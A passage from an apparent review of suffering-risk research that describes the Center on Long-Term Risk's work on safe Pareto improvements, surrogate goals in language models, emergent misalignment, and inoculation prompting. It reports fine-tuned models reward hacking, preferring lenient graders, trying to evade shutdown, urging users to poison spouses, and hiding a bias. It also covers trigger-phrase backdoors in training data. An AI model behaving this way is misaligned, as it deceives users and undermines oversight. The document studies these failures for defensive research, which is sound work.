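Call the original game Γ and the game under the new instructions Γˢ. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ, and let *u*ᵢ measure how good an outcome is for player *i* by that player's own original standards. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty,

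*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*.

To compare two outcomes that nobody can predict, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives:

- **Dominated actions.** A representative never takes an action that is strictly worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Removing such an action doesn't change how the representatives play.
- **Isomorphic games.** If two games have the same strategic structure under different labels, the representatives play them in the same way. A representative who would make a demand in one makes the matching move in the other.

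The players can therefore write instructions that make real fighting a dominated action and add a harmless action with the same strategic role. Once the representatives rule out the dominated action, they face a game with the same structure as the original. They make demands exactly when they would have before, but a clash does less damage.

The assumption about isomorphic games is the most questionable one. It is reasonable for a representative that takes its instructions at face value, but less reasonable for one that knows the new threat is harmless and could choose differently as a result.

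Later work has looked for SPIs that rely on simpler commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use "token games", in which players announce moves after committing to real actions that depend on the result. They also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. They report that these methods substantially outperform earlier ones in their experiments. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the framework to a third person choosing which of two games others will play. Research on SPIs is therefore active, though a small circle produces much of it. Nathaniel Sauerberg, for instance, is a former CLR summer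 fellow, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026).

### An illustration

The following example uses invented numbers. Two agents want the same resource, and each can demand it or yield. If both demand it, they fight and lose 10 each. The table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's, with and without a harmless substitute for the fight, in which each loses 1 instead of 10.

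| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs with a real fight | Payoffs with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | 0.2 | −10, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first demands | 0.3 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0.3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both yield | 0.2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Expected payoff | | −0.4, −0.4 | 1.4, 1.4 |

With a real fight, the first agent's expected payoff is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. If the substitute replaces the fight and the agents play as before, that expected payoff rises to 1.4. The agents can see that they gain without knowing the probabilities, because both payoffs rise in one row and neither falls in any other.

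Play stays the same only if the delegates treat the substitute as a loss of 10, although the people or systems they represent lose only 1. If the delegates treated it as a loss of 1, they would be playing a different game, in which they had much less reason to yield.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the two agents. If neither cares about suffering, an outcome that both prefer could still be terrible for others. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents fail to agree on the values of a successor system. In the original outcome, one of them sets off a doomsday device. In the improved outcome, both try to take over without such devices, which is clearly better but still dangerous for everyone else.

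### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI makes everyone better off than their original strategies would. Some agents may still not want to take part, since agents may choose different strategies once they know that an SPI is available. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list describes three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and the problem of selecting an SPI.

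**Higher demands.** Suppose the second agent in the illustration starts to demand every time, while the first still does so half the time. The first agent loses 1 from the substitute in half of their encounters and gets nothing in the rest, so its expected payoff is −0.5, slightly worse than the −0.4 it had before the SPI. The second agent's expected payoff is 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 it would get by leaving its behaviour unchanged. If fights were still real, demanding every time against the same opponent would give it −3. The danger of a fight had limited its demands, and the SPI removed most of that danger. Insurers face the same problem when insured people take more risks.

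The natural answer is to take part only if the other side doesn't demand more as a result. DiGiovanni calls one version of this condition participation independence: an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires the demands to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. The difference matters because an agent that raises its demands, expecting a less harmful conflict, may then meet a counterpart that will only fight a real one. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

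Surrogate goals have a version of the same problem. Once only burnt money is at stake, Bob wants his agent to be more stubborn, because refusing no longer harms him. If Alice foresees this, she may return to the advertisements. Oesterheld has therefore argued that the surrogate goal should come before other bargaining commitments, so that the agent making those commitments would itself lose something if the surrogate threat were carried out.

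**Signalling.** An agent may refuse an SPI in order to look dangerous. In the illustration, an agent that insists on real fights and always demands gets 4 when the other agent yields and −10 when it doesn't. Refusing beats the 1.4 from joining the SPI only if the other agent yields more than about 81 per cent of the time. That makes refusing a poor gamble, but an agent might take it if it believed that others see willingness to join an SPI as a sign of weakness.

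Many outcomes are better than a fight for both agents. They could replace the fight with the first agent's favourite outcome, worth 4 to the first and 0 to the second, or with the second agent's favourite, worth 0 to the first and 4 to the second. Each agent prefers a different replacement, so they face the original bargaining problem again when selecting an SPI.

Oesterheld has also pointed out what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI improves on the default instructions, but it is not necessarily the best choice for someone who is free to choose any strategy. Bob may do better with a surrogate goal than with his present agent, and better still with an agent that never gives in.

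### What renegotiation can guarantee

The main attempt at CLR to overcome these obstacles is *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), presented at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2025. Its players do assign probabilities to what others will do, and each tries to maximize its own expected payoff. As in the earlier work on program equilibrium, the players submit programs that can read each other.

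In their example, two people ask AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If each person believes that the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, both submit a program that always insists on their favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

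A renegotiation program avoids this in four steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. It looks up the improvement, if any, that each program would accept in place of that outcome.
4. If both programs name the same improvement, it carries out its part. Otherwise it acts as it originally would have.

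If both programs replace a clash over slots 1 and 2 with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0. Neither program has to lower its original demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues first prove that using programs of this kind is an SPI. They then show that each player will always prefer some renegotiation program to one that cannot renegotiate if two conditions hold. Players must choose renegotiation when it doesn't affect their expected payoff, and they must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The second condition means that a program that ends up not renegotiating with a player must treat that player exactly as it would have treated the player's original program.

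Their next theorem addresses the selection problem. Under similar assumptions, each player will accept renegotiation at least up to the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. This set of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example it is 1 for each person, which is what slot 3 provides. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain that each player gets no less than from their least preferred trade. The players don't need to agree in advance on a particular improvement.

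DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that in games where interests partly conflict, players can hold beliefs that lead them to do no better than this guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The two people might end up with slot 3, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each of them an average of 2. The theorem therefore protects players from disaster without ensuring a good deal, but the protection matters more to an organization that wants to prevent the worst outcomes.

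In the illustration with the two agents, the minimum is 0, the payoff from yielding to a demand. The details of the fallback matter because if a clash always gives both agents 0, an agent loses nothing by demanding. It gets 0 when the other demands too, the same as for yielding, and 4 instead of 2 when the other yields. DiGiovanni acknowledges in the 2026 agenda that one of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He expects a conditional offer to solve this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

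The theorems also assume that programs can read each other perfectly and that players choose them independently. DiGiovanni writes that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds when one agent commits before another, but outsiders can't check this. The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may fail if agents respond to crude labels such as "uses SPIs" rather than to each other's exact behaviour. An agent must also be able to verify what its counterpart would have done in other circumstances, which is much harder than observing what it did.

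In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni also simplifies by assuming that there are only two agents at a time, that their commitments are fully credible, and that neither has private information. He does not expect credibility problems or private information to change much about which measures look most promising. This judgement is unproven, and readers have some reason to doubt it, because private information is one of the standard explanations for why rational parties fight.

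### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. A successful method would make the model give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

They compared four methods. The first and simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave examples of how to recognize a surrogate threat. The second was to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on surrogate threats paired with its own earlier answers to the matching ordinary threats. The third used separate calls to the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation. The fourth was the same, except that they trained a model specifically to do the translation.

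Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both beat the simple prompt by a wide margin. The researchers also looked for side effects. An agent that has learned to avoid burnt money might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat. The three-step method did best on side effects because inputs that contain no surrogate threat go to the model as usual. Fine-tuning and prompting had strong unwanted effects on some tests and models.

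The success of the three-step method is consistent with the earlier doubt about isomorphic games. The model that makes the final decision is never told that the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this design partly because they worried that a model told this would be less likely to give in.

This is good evidence that the target's side of the arrangement can work in simple cases. It does not yet show that surrogate goals would deflect threats in practice, because the experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe in the goal and switch threats. An operator can also remove the three-step procedure at any time, so another party would have little reason to trust it. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026, and the target could only give in or refuse. If agents could also negotiate or call the police, those responses would need translating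 too.

### The 2026 agenda

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff had begun to draft policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use SPIs, and planned to turn them into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" for AI companies in 2026. They had also studied how attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

They discussed the proposals at a workshop in February 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) records that participants from outside CLR stressed the need to clarify the concepts further and to test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The agenda that followed in April gives much of its space to these two tasks. The workshop seems to have persuaded the staff that they were not ready to ask companies for much.

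DiGiovanni concedes in the agenda that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without CLR's help. He argues for the work because earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, might first make hasty commitments that rule SPIs out. The agenda is therefore mostly about keeping SPIs possible. Its value depends on how likely such mistakes are and whether anyone can prevent them, and there are no good estimates of either.

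The **evaluations** are meant to find models that endorse such commitments, overlook an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or reason badly about the subject. DiGiovanni also wants to catch models that are overconfident about disputed theory or rush into a serious decision when they have time to investigate. He plans to begin with ordinary chats, then move on to negotiations between AI agents and later to more elaborate simulated environments. He would also test simple remedies, such as giving a model reading material on SPIs. The tests focus on narrow failures because broadly changing how models bargain could have large and harmful side effects.

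By the summer, the staff had posted a brief report on their first tests of whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a recommended workflow and rough criteria for what counts as unambiguously bad. The code is in a private repository that DiGiovanni offers to share with collaborators. The tests are at an early stage, and even clear failures would be hard to interpret. DiGiovanni thinks such failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how much can be learned about future models from current ones. If the results are uninformative, he intends to put more effort into theory and automation.

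The **conceptual work** is about when agents would choose an SPI and how early decisions could prevent one. Its practical products would be a library of scenarios, a checklist of risk factors and a short case for technical staff at AI companies. DiGiovanni wants to include historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, and to cover how the comparison fails. The staff have since published posts on how to think about bargaining, including one that criticizes the common assumption that agents play an equilibrium.

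The third part of the agenda is preparing for **research automation**. DiGiovanni reports that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given ample context. He and his colleagues are building a benchmark to learn which tasks they can delegate to models. Its tasks would include finding flaws in arguments, proving formal results and reproducing unpublished CLR findings. They plan to keep the benchmark internal for now because companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning, which might also have harmful uses.

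All three parts advanced in the first half of 2026, but the Center on Long-Term Risk describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity on this agenda". The staff responded by spending time on recruitment, including an online course. Their plans for 2027 may still change. The shortage of people is a reason to donate, since an extra researcher could make a visible difference. It also means the programme depends heavily on DiGiovanni's judgement.

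### Could AI companies act on the proposals?

Companies could adopt the easiest suggestions now, before the theory is settled. They could include good explanations of SPIs in training data, or consult a checklist before allowing an AI system to make commitments it can't reverse. Neither step would do much harm if SPIs turned out to be unimportant, provided the training material was accurate about what remains in dispute.

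In another, more troubling example from DiGiovanni, a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system can't consult any humans, and he thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. A safety team might reasonably disagree. Part of the rule's value is its simplicity, and the exception would let the system decide for itself whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether humans are out of reach. A system with bad aims could misuse both judgements.

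Actual surrogate goals are further off. Experiments with language models suggest that a company could give one to its own agents, but other parties would need some way to verify it. Companies would have to let outsiders inspect how their systems make decisions, or prove the relevant facts without giving that access. DiGiovanni doesn't ask for this yet, and writes that the aim for now is to preserve the option where feasible, not to push for expensive or far-reaching changes to training.

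CLR's public reports up to the summer of 2026 mention no company that has adopted any of these proposals. When the staff published the agenda in April, they were still planning to write the pitch to companies, so the lack of adoption is little evidence about whether companies would be willing. The benefits of the SPI work so far are therefore theory, early experiments and a clearer list of unsolved problems.

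## The work on malicious traits in language models

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) help only agents that would rather avoid a destructive fight. An agent that wants its opponent to suffer may value the destruction and so gain nothing from a harmless substitute. The second research programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is about how an AI system might come to want others to suffer. Its researchers deliberately give language models bad traits, watch how the traits spread, and look for ways to stop them.

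In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), Niels Warncke explains why CLR studies language models. Nobody can experiment on the future systems that worry CLR, and no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it is hard to work backwards from the goal of preventing s-risks to a useful experiment. Warncke prefers research that would be informative in many different futures, and today's models at least let researchers study how malicious traits emerge.

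### Why spite came first

The work began in 2023 with a theoretical post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. The spite may be general, or aimed at a particular group or at those who have wronged the agent. An agent that punishes cheats only to deter them isn't spiteful by this definition.

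The earlier example of two countries shows how spite affects bargaining. The territory is worth 100, war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, and both would accept any split that gives the first country between 40 and 80. Now suppose that each country values a loss to its rival as much as an equal gain for itself. War would leave the first country 20 ahead of the second, so the first will refuse any share below 60, and the second will refuse to let it have more than 60. Both would accept only a 60–40 split, and the slightest disagreement about the odds of winning a war rules that out too.

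A spiteful system might also cause suffering without any conflict, because it values the harm. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to protect them. If developers could make a system's preferences less spiteful, the change might last even if they failed to align the system in other ways.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

- A spiteful agent may win more concessions, because others believe it will accept heavy losses in a fight. Training that rewards results would then favour spite.
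- Harming others may raise an agent's score directly. If developers keep only the agent that comes first, it can win by dragging its rivals down.
- A model that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating when it does them no good.
- Spite may arise by accident from some narrower lesson. Human vengefulness may be a case of this, since people often take more revenge than deterrence requires.

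One of their examples shows how excessive punishment could escape notice. Two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other, so neither carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness. The developers see two cooperative agents until something goes wrong after release.

The suggested remedies are fairly simple. Developers could score agents on absolute performance instead of rank, replace some zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and filter vindictive behaviour out of the human examples used in training. They would still need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, and evidence that the changes don't make a system much less competitive.

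Reducing spite could also backfire, because opponents may offer worse deals to a well-intentioned system if they think it has become less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because opponents often can't observe how spiteful a system is or have already committed themselves. Even so, they judged reducing spite to be only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

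It is harder to influence the goals of a system that developers have failed to align. If habits from early training become final goals, developers have to predict both which habits will form and what goals they will lead to. If early habits have no lasting effect, a scoring rule that rewards less spiteful behavior could still help, but only if the system adopts goals that resemble the rule rather than just acting as if it had. Macé and colleagues were not confident that either approach would work. They kept spite in their portfolio because alignment research had not ruled the idea out and some of the remedies seemed to need little effort.

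### From measuring traits to steering them

The next step was to find out whether real models had such traits. In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), Taylor proposed studying "s-risk conducive properties", features that would make an advanced system more likely to start or escalate a catastrophic conflict. She left dangerous capabilities to other organizations, which were already testing for them. CLR would look for missing skills, such as the ability to spot a deal that benefits everyone, and for harmful tendencies, such as making large threats or punishing people far too harshly.

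A useful test would have to predict what a system does in a high-stakes conflict, but nobody can simulate such a conflict faithfully. Taylor instead wanted to check whether a test predicts behaviour across the situations that researchers can create. She also wanted to compare different tests of the same trait and see whether small changes in wording altered the results.

In one project described in the agenda, Maxime Riché was training models to behave spitefully in simple games based on the prisoner's dilemma, to see whether they would be spiteful elsewhere. In another version, the model acted for a spiteful user, to test whether it stayed spiteful once that user had gone. In a second project, Julian Stastny was working with models that produced an insult, in capitals or lower case, in response to a trigger phrase. He wanted to know whether training on ordinary lower-case text, without the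 trigger, would make the hidden insult appear only in lower case. If so, developers might be able to soften bad behaviour that they could not find.

Taylor argued that this sort of work matters most for systems that are not fully aligned, because a fully aligned system whose operator disliked spite would remove the trait on its own, and an operator who liked spite would not install the remedy. She doubted whether results on current models would carry over to much more advanced ones, and thought the skill CLR's researchers would gain was a stronger reason to pursue the agenda.

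A year later, CLR's empirical team had moved on to personas. *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025) described this work as building on the measurement agenda. The team now wanted to understand and steer the traits as well as measure them. It also began to consider motives for creating suffering outside conflict, which made sadism and punitiveness more prominent.

The idea behind personas is that certain traits tend to occur together. In human writing, someone who hides a flaw in a customer's software is probably not honest and kind in other respects. A model trained on that writing may learn the association, so further training it to hide such flaws may also make it dishonest or unkind in other ways. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the helpful assistant is itself roughly a recombination of characters the model had already learned.

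If this is right, personas could be useful where direct training is hard. For example, developers may unknowingly reward cheating because it is difficult to design tasks that a model can't cheat on. They might do better to influence what kind of character the model takes itself to be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) cites several results that fit the pattern, some unrelated to malice. In one, models trained on a few examples of honesty became honest in new situations.

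In the first half of 2026, most of the team's publications were about selective generalization, or how to teach a model one trait without another. The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its summer update that it had decided to narrow the work to malevolent personas and would soon share an updated agenda. Its research list does not yet include one, so anyone assessing the programme now has to rely on a written plan that the staff have already decided to change.

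### How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

The best-known result in this field is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first released as a preprint in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

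They also asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. Its answers included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a few selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, against 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Because the questions were chosen to reveal the problem, these rates do not predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

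To help isolate the cause, the researchers trained three control groups of models: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with the user asking for flawed code, for example for teaching. None of these groups showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most revealing because the code was identical and only its apparent purpose had changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the content of the answers doesn't explain the effect by itself, and that the intent a model perceives in the assistant's behaviour also matters.

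They then tested whether the effect depended on code. They instructed a model to be evil and had it produce number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. Many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the format of the questions resembled the training data. Numbers from a model without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

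The usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant is not the cause either. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder without that training also gave many misaligned answers after being trained on insecure code. This evidence is less clear because the raw model replied to everything with code. The researchers therefore had to embed their questions in a web program, where malicious answers are hard to distinguish from merely insecure ones.

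CLR's researchers then looked for milder data that would do the same. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and four co-authors built a dataset of more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. According to CLR's summary, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. The models also learned to exploit new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to evade shutdown. Training on a control dataset of very similar examples without reward hacking did not have this effect.

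Taylor and her co-authors called their evidence preliminary. They had shown the models finished examples of cheating, whereas a model in real training would learn to cheat through trial and error. Finding out whether that has the same effect will take more realistic experiments.

Anders Woodruff went further by using training data that contained no misconduct. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), he trained models on statements of unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9 per cent of the time. Training on popular tastes did not produce the effect, and Woodruff's other comparisons also pointed to unpopularity as the cause. A developer who checks a dataset only for harmful content would miss data like this.

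These results fit the persona account, in which a model picks up an unpleasant or deviant character from a few hints. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides evidence against the simplest version of that account. Researchers gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values. When ordinary versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 played eight toxic characters, all the characters scored low on care and fairness. Models trained on insecure code matched none of these characters. They still scored high on care and fairness, and their scores on other values, such as loyalty and authority, went up.

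The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant's character has partly collapsed, and that a switch to a villainous character does not fully explain the change. A questionnaire is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can describe itself as kind and still give vicious advice. The difference still matters for CLR because a broken assistant may do harm erratically, while the s-risk argument is about a system that steadily pursues harm as a goal.

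### Inoculation prompting

CLR's main contribution to preventing these effects is a technique that sounds perverse, because it involves asking a model for the very trait that nobody wants. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduce it with a harmless example:

1. They took short mathematics questions and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on this data used both Spanish and capitals, even in conversations on other subjects.
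2. They went back to the original model and added a standing instruction to every training example: "You always speak in Spanish." They left the questions and answers as they were.
3. They trained the model on the new data, then removed the instruction and asked it questions on other subjects.
4. The model almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often used capitals.

An instruction about capitals had the opposite result, and the model responded in Spanish with normal capitalization. The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most where it predicts the data poorly. Given an instruction to speak Spanish, the model already predicts Spanish, so training on Spanish text changes it little. It still fails to predict the capitals, so training changes its general behaviour to account for them.

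Inoculation also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the trained models gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without the sentence. But they kept the narrow habit, so the model trained on insecure code continued to write it.

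Any added text might conceivably have done this, so the researchers compared four instructions on the insecure-code data.

| What the instruction told the model | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| It is malicious and evil | Mostly |
| It often writes code with a subtle error, but is otherwise harmless | Mostly |
| It writes code for users and is otherwise harmless | No |
| Nothing meaningful, only a trigger word | No |

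The third instruction is a placebo, almost the same as the second but without the mention of errors. It failed, which is good evidence that the instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour.

Another experiment supports the explanation about surprise. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

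They also tried the method on a hidden trigger. In a set of 12,000 coding examples, half contained a special word and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. A model trained on the set behaved badly only when the word appeared. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token", without naming it, largely prevented this. Developers might therefore protect a model from sabotaged data without knowing which examples are bad, though they would have to guess roughly what form the sabotage takes.

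The protection is incomplete. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" can bring the broad misalignment back, although that sentence did not appear in training and doesn't ask for anything malicious. Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

### How much of the effect is real

Early in 2026, Riché and Warncke published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a correction to this line of research. If every training example begins with the same instruction, a model may learn to show its new traits only when that instruction is present. Researchers who then remove the instruction will see less of the bad trait, partly because the prompt no longer matches the training examples. The good trait can fade for the same reason.

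Riché and Warncke examined seven inoculation set-ups. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, varying the wording of the instruction largely removed the problem. It could also bring back the wanted trait, but it brought back some of the unwanted trait too. Some of inoculation's apparent success therefore came from always using the same words.

The original results already contained a hint of this. When the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also became worse at learning capitals, though Qwen did not. The confound can't account for everything, because the placebo was as fixed as the other instructions but had no effect on emergent misalignment. Still, the size of the benefit in the 2025 experiments is less certain than the headline results suggest. Two of the original co-authors published the problem themselves, which speaks well of CLR.

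Stratified inoculation, a later method, tries to avoid the problem by using the unpleasant instruction only with doubtful data and training the model on clearly safe examples under varied, ordinary instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that prompts similar to the unpleasant instruction bring out the unwanted trait no more often than in a model trained on clean data. Safe examples need to make up only 5 per cent of the data if developers repeat them until they fill a quarter of the training.

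Inoculation prompting also can't help with a trait that no instruction will bring out, such as an ability the model doesn't have yet. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The researchers train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the real task, then remove the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training does less to instill it in the second.

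They compared three versions of this method with inoculation prompting and three other techniques, across nine set-ups and five families of models. The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech, a new capability and emergent misalignment from three sources. The three versions offered the best available trade-offs between keeping the good trait and suppressing the bad one. The basic version also left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did.

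The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The versions that preserve more of the wanted trait also generally suppress the unwanted one less and leave more triggers. The approach is awkward for CLR's purposes too, because protecting a model against sadism this way would require someone to build a sadistic adapter first and then make sure it was discarded.

### Does competition make models spiteful?

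None of these experiments directly tests the 2023 theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has done some work that does, but it has not published the results. According to CLR's 2025 review, its researchers first considered how the goals a model forms early in training affect its later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, produces spite when the model practises on constant-sum games. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute paid for part of this work.

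In a constant-sum game, such as chess, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. Training a model on such games therefore rewards the goal of raising its own score and the goal of lowering its opponent's score equally. The two goals lead to different behavior only later, in situations where both sides could gain. A model that had learned to raise its own score would then cooperate, while one that had learned to lower its opponent's would not.

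CLR has not made public which models or games it used, or what it found. This is unfortunate because this experiment has the clearest practical use. If competitive games make models spiteful, developers have a specific reason to change how they train them. If they don't, one of the four routes to spite looks less likely, at least for current kinds of models.

It would also fill a gap in method, because the published studies of emergent misalignment and inoculation mostly train models on finished examples, whereas companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes in a footnote to the agenda that its account of how personas form is less likely to hold for reinforcement learning. Riché and seven co-authors argued in 2026 that safety researchers should try to shape the motives a model explores during this training, but they did not report an experiment.

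### Is this work specific to suffering risks?

A donor could accept all these findings and still ask why a suffering-focused charity should pay for them. General safety researchers study the same things, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the work on emergent misalignment. Some of what CLR lists under personas has no obvious link to suffering. One example is *Value Leakage* (2026), a useful paper that any safety organization might have funded. In it, Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, including Warncke, found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when a user was considering an investment in its maker, Anthropic, than in OpenAI. The model mostly failed to mention this bias.

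The Center on Long-Term Risk replies by distinguishing a system that is indifferent to people from one with a motive to harm them, the same distinction that led it to study conflict. On this view, studying how malice emerges does more to address s-risks than working on misalignment in general.

That is a good argument for studying malice, but most experiments so far have measured something broader, namely any misaligned answer, from bad advice to fantasies of power. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and their models often behaved well. Taylor set a higher standard for a preference in the measurement agenda. A system prefers an outcome if, across a wide range of contexts, it chooses actions that it believes will make that outcome more likely. Nobody has shown that a model trained on insecure code prefers suffering in this sense.

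No experiment links any of these traits to suffering on a large scale either. It would be unreasonable to demand one, since it would require the systems that CLR wants to prepare for. CLR describes the programme as "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Its staff admit that strong optimization might produce certain traits whatever persona a model starts with, or that advanced systems might have characters too alien for human categories. But they say they know of nothing else they could study today that is much more likely to apply to future systems. Readers of their 2025 case raised the more immediate difficulty that a model contains an enormous number of possible personas, and nobody knows which of them affect its behaviour, or when.

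Readers can reasonably ask for a test of malice separate from general misbehaviour. For instance, a researcher could let a model give up some of its own points to reduce another player's, and check whether it still does so unprovoked and with nothing to gain. If some kinds of training raised that tendency and inoculation lowered it, CLR would have evidence about the trait that its argument depends on. The decision to focus on malevolent personas should make such experiments more likely, and the updated agenda will show whether the staff have planned any.

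## The Center for Reducing Suffering and the smaller groups

CLR's experiments on malicious traits will matter most if the first powerful AI systems resemble today's and if malice is likely to cause great suffering. The staff of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) don't want to rely on either assumption. They write books and essays on how best to reduce suffering in general, and they teach introductory courses.

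### An open-ended programme

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Plan* divides the organisation's research into suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation (working out what to do in practice). The staff don't mind who does the research. They hope to start a project that spans many academic disciplines and to pass its results to effective altruists and animal advocates who can act on them. The Center's *Essay contest* on space expansion and future suffering, announced in late 2026, is one attempt to involve outsiders.

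The Center for Reducing Suffering studies a wide range of questions, including whether some agony is worse than any amount of mild pain and whether choosing officials by lottery would keep cruel people out of power. It also asks how likely a severe s-risk is and how to reduce suffering from sources nobody has thought of yet.

CRS's researchers sort s-risks by how they would come about:

- **Incidental s-risks** are side effects. Someone pursues a goal in the most efficient way, and the method happens to cause enormous suffering. The people responsible may not know, may not care, or may not want to pay for a kinder method.
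- **Agential s-risks** involve someone who wants to cause harm, whether to carry out a threat or out of hatred or sadism.
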